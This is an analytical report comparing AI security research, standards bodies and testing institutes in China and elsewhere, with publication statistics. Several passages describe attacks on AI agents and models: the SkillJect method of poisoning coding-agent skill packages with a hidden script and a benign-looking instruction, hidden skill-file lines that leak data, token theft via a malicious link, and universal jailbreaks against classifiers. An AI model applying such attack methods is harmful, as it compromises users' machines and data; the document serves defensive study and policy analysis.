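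Until 2026, a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies handled most of the committee's AI work. On March 20 the committee announced a separate working group, WG9, and invited organisations to join. Its tasks include studying the state of AI security standards and proposing a standards system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). The group's English name varies between sources, again because of the word *anquan*. Concordia AI calls it the AI Safety Working Group, while SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* uses "AI Security".

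Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it. The four vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT, an industry tester; Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, an emergency response centre; Sheng Xiaobao of the police ministry's Third Research Institute; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Western analysts regard the Evaluation Center as the public face of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

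The membership is much wider. In May 2026, over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's second full meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI, whose newsletter is a main English source on the group, is itself a member.

Its members turn research findings into requirements, so its output is a poor measure of new science. In December 2024 the industry ministry created its own AI standards committee, with 41 members, including managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) lists AI risk management among the new committee's subjects, so the two committees' work could easily overlap.

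### The OpenClaw case

OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, gave nearly all these institutions the same problem at the same time. It runs on a user's own computer, takes instructions in ordinary language and acts through whichever language model the user connects. In early 2026 it spread very quickly in China, where people called running it "raising lobsters", after its mascot.

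One serious flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, was a conventional software mistake. Early versions did not authenticate requests from the same computer, presumably because only the owner should be able to send them. But a link that the owner clicks can also trigger such a request. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), an attacker who got someone to click a malicious link could obtain the token that controls the agent, then run any program on the machine, steal passwords or encrypt the disk.

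Other weaknesses came from OpenClaw's reliance on a language model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers 205 attack cases, which the researchers ran once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and once with Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. With either model, OpenClaw too readily helped an attacker explore the system and the network around it. It was also weak where it takes in outside material and updates its stored state. It was better at resisting attempts to run code directly, at least with the OpenAI model. Since the main weaknesses remained when the model changed, much of the problem probably lies in the agent program.

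*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that about 500,000 installations worldwide were reachable from the internet, and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws.

AI Safety in China describes three responses from Chinese researchers. Tsinghua and Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, wrote a five-layer security framework that covers an agent's whole life cycle. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing released an audit tool that turns general advice into runnable checks. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability, disclosed it and produced a patch.

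Chinese law differs most from practice elsewhere on vulnerability disclosure. Regulations in force since September 2021 give vendors two days to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists or share them with any foreign organisation except the vendor, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains. A Chinese team could therefore report a flaw to OpenClaw's developers abroad, but not to a foreign university or security company. The regulations cover network products, so they plainly apply to a flaw like the one behind the malicious link, but it is much less clear whether they apply to a jailbreak.

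Official bodies were moving at the same time:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Warned of prompt injection, misread instructions, malicious plugins and known flaws |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also covered misinformation |
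| Spring | CNCERT | Wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| Spring | TC260 | Drafted a practice guide, from installation to removal |
| Spring | TC260 | Published a 90-page report on agents, with 11 threats and eight proposed standards |
| September 14 | TC260 | Issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework |

The government guidance did not follow simply from the research. The first official warning came only five days after the first published advisory, and *AI Safety in China* does not connect the three research projects to the guidance. The clearest link is CAICT, which helped find and patch a flaw, belongs to the ministry that issued the first warning, and supplies a vice-chair of WG9.

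Chinese researchers have also studied a risk similar to the one CNCERT raised about plugins. SkillJect, an attack that AI Safety in China lists among recent Chinese work, poisons the "skill" packages that add abilities to coding agents. It hides malicious code in a helper script and adds an innocent-looking instruction to the package's documentation to make the agent run the script. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for inserting a malicious instruction alone. A filter that reads only the documentation would probably miss the attack, so a defender has to check whether the documentation and the code match.

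The industry alliance that had collected the companies' safety commitments concentrated on cloud providers, gathering good practices and running security tests. This was an efficient choice, because one provider's settings can protect or expose many users. The public warnings also reached people. Posts about the "lobster" manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, but it is unknown how many users updated their software.

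By September, rules on agents had moved from emergency notices into general policy. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote Framework 3.0 with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework makes agents a separate category of risk. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), from South Korea's OhmyNews, compares the framework's rules for agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service.

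### Military and police research

The armed forces publish some AI security research. In January 2026 the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, released *JPU*, a paper on defending language models against jailbreaks. It combines that defence with unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.

English-language papers are probably a poor sample of AI research by China's military and police. CSET found that their researchers publish the overwhelming majority of their AI papers in Chinese. Their AI output has grown while their total output has fallen. The military produces the largest share, on subjects such as autonomous vehicles and tracking several targets at once. The police concentrate on detecting forgeries and on recognising people by face, fingerprint and gait. Computer vision is the main field, and most of these subjects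 are uses of AI rather than studies of its security. Forgery detection comes closest to AI security, since a forger may adapt an image to defeat the detector.

Ties between universities and the security services are better documented, mainly through Dakota Cary's 2021 CSET study of six universities with past connections to state-backed hacking groups. The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* summarises the evidence. The connections vary widely in strength. Hainan University had employed a professor who took part in hacking operations. Xidian University in Xi'an began a joint graduate programme in 2017 with the Guangdong branch of the security evaluation center that now supplies a vice-chair of WG9. Zhejiang University had no direct tie to any particular hacking campaign, but many military hackers had studied there.

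Most of the work Cary found at these universities was AI for cybersecurity, such as software that detects intruders or looks for bugs. The clear exception was Zhejiang, where researchers studied how to attack and defend AI systems themselves, including data poisoning and backdoors. Academics around the world publish on the same subjects, so a paper on backdoors from Zhejiang is not evidence that its authors work for the state. Cary was concerned that close relations with the universities give the security services quick access to new techniques and to the people who understand them.

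The Ministry of State Security has also become more open about its interest in AI. In a 2026 article, minister Chen Yixin cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that network attack and defence had entered a stage of "AI against AI". He proposed a platform for supervising AI security and regular guidance on risks, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* (2026). The article concerns threats to China and does not describe the ministry's own research.

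Publication counts can miss research that an institution keeps secret. Harbin Institute of Technology may work on top-secret government projects, and its cybersecurity school advertised nine government-funded research projects. Yet of the 51 AI papers from Harbin that CSET examined, 49 were about medicine and only two about cybersecurity. CSET concluded from government reports and the university's descriptions of its laboratories that Harbin was probably doing research on AI and cybersecurity without publishing it. Hainan University had put the websites of its cybersecurity school and related institutes behind passwords.

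## Who does AI security research outside China?

As in China, universities elsewhere devise many of the attacks and defences, and developers protect their own products. The clearest difference is that government staff in Britain and the United States test some of the most capable models before release, under agreements with the companies that build them. No Chinese body appears to have a similar arrangement.

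### Universities

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing prompt injection, in which an AI agent handles email, bank transfers and travel bookings. In 2025 members of the group and Google DeepMind proposed a defence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled by hostile text, whereas many defences try to make the model better at spotting it.

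One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find Bob's address in his last email, then send him the report". A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can only return the address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. Text hidden in the email can supply a false address, but it can't add a step to the program, and a rule can stop the report from going to a stranger. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Someone has to write the rules, and they don't stop false information planted in an email from appearing in a summary.

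David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, trains models to ignore instructions planted in outside material. In 2025 the group and Meta released Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model trained to prefer answers that ignored such instructions over answers that obeyed them.

Researchers from ETH Zurich, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested this model and 11 other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time. Google's 2017 contest could not have exposed this weakness because its attacks were blind.

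In Germany, Yang Zhang's group at CISPA compares jailbreaks under the same conditions in *JailbreakRadar* (2025). Researchers in Tübingen, including Maksym Andriushchenko, showed in October 2025 that a few lines hidden in a long "skill" file could make an agent leak private data. SkillJect, the Chinese attack on coding agents, exploits the same kind of file. The University of Toronto's best-known contribution to testing agents is ToolEmu (2023), which uses a language model to simulate the tools an agent calls, so testers don't have to build a working bank or mailbox.

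### Developers and testing firms

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the most detailed company defences against jailbreaks. Its Constitutional Classifiers are two filters, one for what the user sends and one for what the model answers. The team listed allowed and forbidden topics in plain language, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained the filters on them. In automated tests, the filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Against an earlier version, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question, and none found one. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration, however, someone found one within a week.

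Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the team's experience and reports that attackers rarely need gradients to break a real product. A weakness in the surrounding software is often enough. Microsoft was reporting on its own products, and a company can choose which failures to publish.

Customers can also hire outside firms such as Gray Swan AI, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers founded. It tests models and sells protection for them. In 2025 it ran a public contest, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Attackers can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke their rules within 100 attempts.

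China has such firms too. RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua, sells security testing and was among the first Chinese companies to do so. Commercial testers everywhere depend on their clients' goodwill. The largest American developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes the fullest official figures on staff and funding. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Not all of this funding is for AI security, because the institute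 also studies whether models behave as intended, how they influence people and how society could cope with misuse.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so it influences groups that have never worked with it.

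The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American models and looks for security flaws and backdoors in foreign ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

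The United States builds far more of the leading models than Britain but spends much less on this kind of testing. AP reported in November 2026 that the US centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and had no permanent head. One director, appointed in April, lost the job within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

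AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST still lists some recent output, including guidance on handling incidents during AI training and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. The centre may therefore have stopped publishing mainly its tests of American models, which outsiders would need to compare the two countries' products fairly.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary. Its 2025 edition had authors from NIST, Northeastern University, a security company and the British and American institutes. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is similar, but it also covers risks that involve no attacker. NIST also convenes a consortium, which began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. NIST has since shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. The consortium's nearest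 Chinese equivalent is the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The institute specialises in testing methods, especially across languages.

### Examining models before release

An outsider who tests a finished chatbot often can't tell whether it refuses a request because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards block an answer that a good jailbreak would bring out. Early access helps a tester find out which. Developers frequently give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Early access also gives the company time to fix any weakness the testers find before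 attackers can use the model.

In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five leading American laboratories now give the centre early access to their models, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

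Britain has similar agreements, although it has no major developer of its own. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month.

British access to new American models looked less secure in 2026. In September, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name all the models and acknowledged the risk of relying on another country's technology.

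Chinese testers have plenty of experience of a different kind. CAICT has carried out third-party evaluations of AI since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that do the work of the British and American AI safety institutes. A good score reassures customers, which gives companies a reason to register their products. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models, but it develops them too.

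Unlike the United States, China requires companies to get approval from the Cyberspace Administration before they offer a chatbot to the public. The regulator checks the service as the public will use it. There is little public evidence that it receives versions with the safeguards removed, or asks how much such a model could help an attacker.

Testing before release would be especially useful in China because so many of its leading models are open-weight. Anyone can download them, and the developer can't withdraw the copies if someone discovers a danger later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends deliberately retraining such models to be harmful before release, to see what a malicious user could turn them into. Foreign testers examine Chinese models, and the American centre has assessed several, but usually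 after the weights are public.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government press release.

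The network had run three joint tests by mid-2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, on AI agents. The report lists every member as a participant except the United States. Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information.

Singapore's strand used English and eight other languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, and others were innocent requests that exposed it to prompt injection. Refusing an innocent request counted as a failure, so an agent could not pass by refusing everything. Two language models and human annotators judged the results. The tools were simulated in ordinary code for consistency. The institutes did not name the models they tested, and they cared more about the method than the scores.

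The 158 fraud and leakage tasks came from eight sources. ETH Zurich's AgentDojo supplied 13, Toronto's ToolEmu supplied 25, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Although the network had no Chinese member, 31 of the tasks, about a fifth, came from Agent-SafetyBench, which Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua created.

China's absence has no settled explanation. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which called for an inclusive international research network, and some Chinese experts attended the San Francisco meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations circulating at the time. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.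 Li and Li (2024), writing in the state newspaper China Daily, called China a "notable absence".

In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still did not list China among the network's members, although the China AI Safety and Development Association has existed since February 2025. The lack of an institute can therefore no longer be the whole explanation. American policy probably makes admission harder. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said the American centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

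The network completed its first guidance document, on automated evaluation of language models, at about the time of its July meeting in Seoul. Chinese researchers can read it like anyone else, but they had no formal role in writing it, and they don't get early notice of problems that members discuss but don't publish.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore belongs to the network and also works closely with Chinese institutions. Its International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and led to the *Singapore Consensus*. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations. Among them were Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI working group, and Xue Lan and Andrew Yao of the Chinese association. The committee also included Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute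 in Montreal.

The longer list of contributors includes staff of CAICT, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and RealAI, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes had representatives, but the American one did not. All contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers or governments.

Several of the priorities they agreed on belong to AI security, including defences against prompt injection, attacks on groups of agents that work together, and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge so that retraining can't easily restore it. A companion report on agents recommends giving each agent an identity, only the permissions it needs and human oversight. China's Framework 3.0 made similar recommendations four months later. The overlap may reflect little more than common security practice,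 but it suggests that the two communities differ less about what would make an agent safe than about who should check it.

Agreeing on priorities is easier than sharing research. Bengio and colleagues make an exception for areas of sensitive intellectual property, which would often include the details of a company's defences or of an attack that still works.

Hong Kong brings researchers together mainly through its universities. In 2023 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) hosted a forum that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organises for Chinese and foreign experts, which included a session on the safety of advanced AI. HKUST researchers also led *SelfDefend* (2025), a jailbreak defence in which a second model checks each request for harmful content while the main model prepares its answer. Their co-authors worked at universities in Singapore and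 the United States and at the bank HSBC.

Hong Kong has less access to foreign institutions than Singapore does. It is not a member of the network, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots there at launch. A Singaporean group can therefore work with both countries' models and take part in the institutes' joint tests, while a Hong Kong group has to rely more on personal and academic ties.

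### Matching the functions

| Function | Outside China | In China | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University research | ETH Zurich, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, CISPA, Tübingen, Toronto | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Developers' security teams | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Partly; ByteDance's separate department dates only from October 2026 |
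| Commercial testing | Gray Swan AI | RealAI | Yes |
| Government tests of released models | UK and US institutes | CAICT | Partly; CAICT mainly certifies products that companies submit |
| Outside tests of unreleased frontier models, by agreement | UK and US institutes | None publicly known | **No Chinese equivalent** |
| Compulsory approval before a public chatbot launches | None in the United States | Cyberspace Administration | **No American equivalent** |
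| Shared vocabulary and guidance | NIST | TC260 | Yes |
| Industry consortium | NIST AI Consortium | AI Industry Alliance | Yes |
| Membership of the institutes' network | Ten members | None; the China AI Safety and Development Association is outside it | **No Chinese member** |

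## Who publishes more, and whose papers are cited more?

Chinese institutions publish about 50% more papers on adversarial machine learning than American institutions do, and more of the highly cited ones, but the American papers receive more citations in total. In the broader field of AI safety, the United States leads in both papers and citations. These results come from ETO's *Research Almanac* and cover 2019 to 2024. China also leads in AI security in an Australian research tracker and in the programme of a leading security conference.

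### How ETO sorts and counts papers

ETO uses the Merged Academic Corpus, which it assembles from many publication databases. Software assigns the papers to topics, using a trained model for some topics and a search for word patterns for others. For AI safety, ETO trained a model on its own broad definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, this model sometimes includes papers that don't belong, so ETO describes all its totals as estimates. A 50% gap between two countries in such data is probably real, but a 2% gap is not meaningful.

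ETO credits an international paper in full to each country involved, so the national totals overlap. A paper that lists no institution counts towards the world total but not towards any country's total.

ETO counts a paper as top-cited if it is among the 10% most cited from its year. This keeps older papers from ranking higher just because they have had more time to be cited. A country's hit rate is the share of its papers that are top-cited. The world average is 10% by definition, but most of the leading countries exceed it. Papers that list no institution probably pull the average down, and a top-cited international paper raises the rate of every country whose researchers worked on it.

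### Adversarial machine learning

The table combines ETO's figures with two calculated columns, total citations and hit rate. Total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper.

| Country | Papers | Growth | Citations per paper | Total citations | Top-cited papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 25.9 | 233,000 | 1,084 | 12.1% |
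| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 263,000 | 854 | 14.1% |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 11.7 | 45,000 | 181 | 4.7% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 35.0 | 49,000 | 218 | 15.5% |
| Australia | 1,013 | +89% | 39.8 | 40,000 | 201 | 19.8% |
| South Korea | 930 | +64% | 25.5 | 24,000 | 102 | 11.0% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 | 28,000 | 136 | 15.0% |
| Canada | 867 | +42% | 26.7 | 23,000 | 110 | 12.7% |
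| Singapore | 641 | +119% | 44.9 | 29,000 | 139 | 21.7% |

China has 27% of the world's papers on the subject and the United States has 18%. Among top-cited papers, the shares are 32% and 26%. China therefore has 48% more papers than the United States overall, but only 27% more top-cited papers.

China's lead is smaller among top-cited papers because 12.1% of its papers (1,084 of 8,984) are top-cited, compared with 14.1% of American papers (854 of 6,064). At the American rate, China would have had about 1,265 top-cited papers. The difference is modest, so China doesn't lead only by publishing large numbers of rarely cited papers. India comes closer to that description, with more than twice as many papers as Britain but fewer top-cited ones.

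More than one in five of Singapore's papers are top-cited, the highest rate in the table. Nanyang Technological University wrote 282 of the country's 641 papers and 71 of its 139 top-cited ones. Without the university's papers, Singapore's rate would still be 18.9%. Co-authorship with researchers in larger countries probably raises its rate, since a paper by Chinese and Singaporean researchers counts in full for both countries.

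### Where the American citations come from

China publishes the most papers, but the United States, in second place, has more citations in total. Multiplying each country's paper count by its average citations per paper gives about 263,000 for the United States, 13% more than China's 233,000, from a third fewer papers.

Most of this advantage comes from a small part of the American output. The 854 top-cited American papers average 226.4 citations, and China's 1,084 average 129.2. Subtracting these papers from each country's total leaves the ordinary ones:

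| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to top-cited papers | 193,000 | 140,000 |
| Citations to all other papers | 69,000 | 93,000 |
| Number of other papers | 5,210 | 7,900 |
| Citations per other paper | 13.3 | 11.7 |

An ordinary American paper is therefore cited only slightly more than an ordinary Chinese one. The gap is much larger among the top-cited papers, which receive almost three quarters of all American citations. If the American top-cited papers had averaged only as many citations as the Chinese ones, the overall American average would fall from 43.3 to 29.6, closing nearly four fifths of the gap with China's average of 25.9.

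The hit rate counts a paper that barely enters the top 10% the same as one that thousands of researchers cite. Saudi Arabia has 132 top-cited papers, more than Canada, but they average only 82.8 citations. The chip company Nvidia has just 32 papers on the subject, but they average 238.9 citations, which gives them slightly more in total than Alibaba's 125 papers.

The most cited papers in a technical field are often those that introduce a problem, a standard test or a method that later researchers have to compare with their own. If that is true of AI security, the citation figures fit the field's history, in which Chinese groups mostly began with problems that others had set. But citation totals can't confirm this explanation, because they also depend on who tends to cite whom.

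### AI safety

In AI safety, ETO finds the United States ahead on every total:

| Country | Papers | Growth | Citations per paper | Total citations | Top-cited papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | +66% | 48.1 | 569,000 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | +365% | 35.5 | 240,000 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | +139% | 32.3 | 84,000 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | +119% | 37.8 | 93,000 | 313 | 12.7% |
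| India | 2,327 | +1,481% | 13.0 | 30,000 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | +177% | 50.9 | 60,000 | 230 | 19.4% |

The American and Chinese hit rates are nearly equal, with 1,643 of 11,829 American papers (13.9%) and 916 of 6,772 Chinese papers (13.5%) among the top-cited. At the American rate, China would have only about 25 more top-cited papers, so the American lead comes from volume, as China's does in adversarial machine learning. American top-cited papers again average more citations, 235.3 compared with 171.8, although this gap is narrower than in adversarial machine learning.

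Google's papers account for some of that difference. Its 119 top-cited AI safety papers average 540 citations each, or about 64,000 in total, equal to two fifths of the total for all 916 of China's top-cited papers. Tsinghua University has more top-cited papers than any other organisation, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but they average 162.9 citations, compared with 365.7 for Carnegie Mellon's.

According to ETO's earlier analysis, which covered 2018 to 2023, Chinese institutions were less prominent in AI safety research than in AI research overall. AI safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide, but its papers were cited more, averaging 28 citations compared with 16 for all AI papers.

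The United States publishes more papers than China, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In the earlier analysis, 30% of about 45,000 papers had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. In the newer figures, which cover about 56,000 papers from 2019 to 2024, the shares are 21% and 12%. These shares imply that the American total fell from about 13,500 papers to 11,829, although the newer period replaced 2018 with a much busier year. American research grew by 66%, so this fall can't be real, and ETO probably changed its data or the way it worked out the shares. The American lead over China is two and a half to one in the older figures and less than two to one in the newer ones, but this difference shouldn't be read as China catching up.

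### Growth within the same period

The growth figures within a single edition are safer to use. In adversarial machine learning, Chinese output slightly more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. If both changed at a steady pace, the two countries published about the same number of papers in 2019, and China published about twice as many in 2024. Over the six years combined, China published 48% more papers, which is closer to its average lead during the period than to its lead in 2024.

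By a similar calculation, China's yearly output of AI safety papers rose from a little over a quarter of the American figure in 2019 to at least three quarters in 2024. The American lead is large over the whole period but may be close to disappearing in the newest papers. However, China started from a low base, and such rapid growth rarely lasts. India's growth of 1,481% also comes from a low base.

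The American decline in adversarial machine learning papers doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are losing interest in attacks on AI. Germany's output fell too, by 13%, while both countries published many more AI safety papers. Some researchers may have moved to subjects such as alignment. Others may have started describing similar work in new terms, which a search for the field's established vocabulary would miss, and American groups may have made that change sooner. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

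### Universities and companies

Nine of the ten organisations that publish most on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and so are nine of the ten with the most top-cited papers. Eight organisations appear on both lists:

| Organisation | Papers | Top-cited papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 545 | 88 | 16.1% |
| Tsinghua University | 384 | 89 | 23.2% |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 355 | 49 | 13.8% |
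| Zhejiang University | 341 | 67 | 19.6% |
| Nanyang Technological University (Singapore) | 282 | 71 | 25.2% |
| Xidian University | 227 | 48 | 21.1% |
| Peking University | 218 | 47 | 21.6% |
| Wuhan University | 204 | 50 | 24.5% |

All the Chinese organisations in the table do better than the national average of 12.1%, most of them by a lot. China's average is lower because thousands of its papers come from less prominent institutions. Leading American universities probably also beat the US average. In AI safety, for instance, Carnegie Mellon's hit rate is 19.5%, compared with 13.9% for the United States as a whole.

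The list exaggerates Chinese dominance in how it counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has many institutes and is much larger than an ordinary university. The Academy also has its own university, and many researchers list both, so the two entries partly count the same papers. Still, no American university is in the top ten. None can have more than 204 papers, the number that put Wuhan in tenth place, so the 6,064 American papers must come from many smaller groups. China has more big centres where a student can join an established team.

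Companies are more evenly matched. Microsoft leads with 140 papers on adversarial machine learning, followed by Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125, IBM with 120 and Google with 109. The next five are Baidu, Amazon, Huawei, the State Grid Corporation of China (which runs most of the country's electricity network) and Nvidia. The five American companies have 451 papers and the five Chinese companies have 385, with joint papers counted once for each company involved. The American papers average about 90 citations and the Chinese ones about 59.

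In AI safety, by contrast, six American companies in the top ten have 1,331 papers, while Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together have 363.

OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and DeepSeek are on neither list, so each published at most 32 papers on adversarial machine learning in the period. Yet Anthropic developed one of the best-documented defences against jailbreaks, and ByteDance now has a department for alignment. A company can therefore spend heavily on securing its models while publishing very few of the papers counted here.

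### The Australian tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, publishes the Critical Technology Tracker, which has a category for AI security called "Adversarial AI". ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) defines it as attacks on AI systems and defences against such attacks, including data poisoning, evasion, model extraction and membership inference. The definition doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, though its general wording may cover them.

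ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains that, for each technology, the tracker uses the 10% of papers from each year with the most citations in the Web of Science, a selective database of journals and conferences. ASPI divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and splits an author's credit again if the author lists institutions in two countries. It uses these credits to calculate each country's share of the world's highly cited research. Because the tracker leaves out all other papers, it can't give a country's hit rate, the share of its papers that are highly cited.

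The counting rule can change how much credit each country gets for a paper. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, which NDSS Symposium (2026) lists as accepted, has four authors at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, one at Duke University and one at Lehigh University. ETO's rule counts it as one paper for China and one for the United States, while ASPI's rule would give China two thirds of a paper and the United States one third.

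ASPI published these shares for highly cited papers on adversarial AI:

| Period | China | Runner-up | China's lead | Chinese institutions in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 30.9% | 25.1% | 1.2 times | 7 |
| 2019–2023 | 31.1% | 19.5% | 1.6 times | 7 |

The United States ranked second in the first period and almost certainly in the later one. ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies*, the source of the earlier figures, also gives the combined share of Australia, Britain and the United States, the three members of the AUKUS security partnership. At 33.7%, it was higher than China's. In the later period it could not have been more than 30.1%, even if Britain and Australia came third and fourth, so China had overtaken the three combined.

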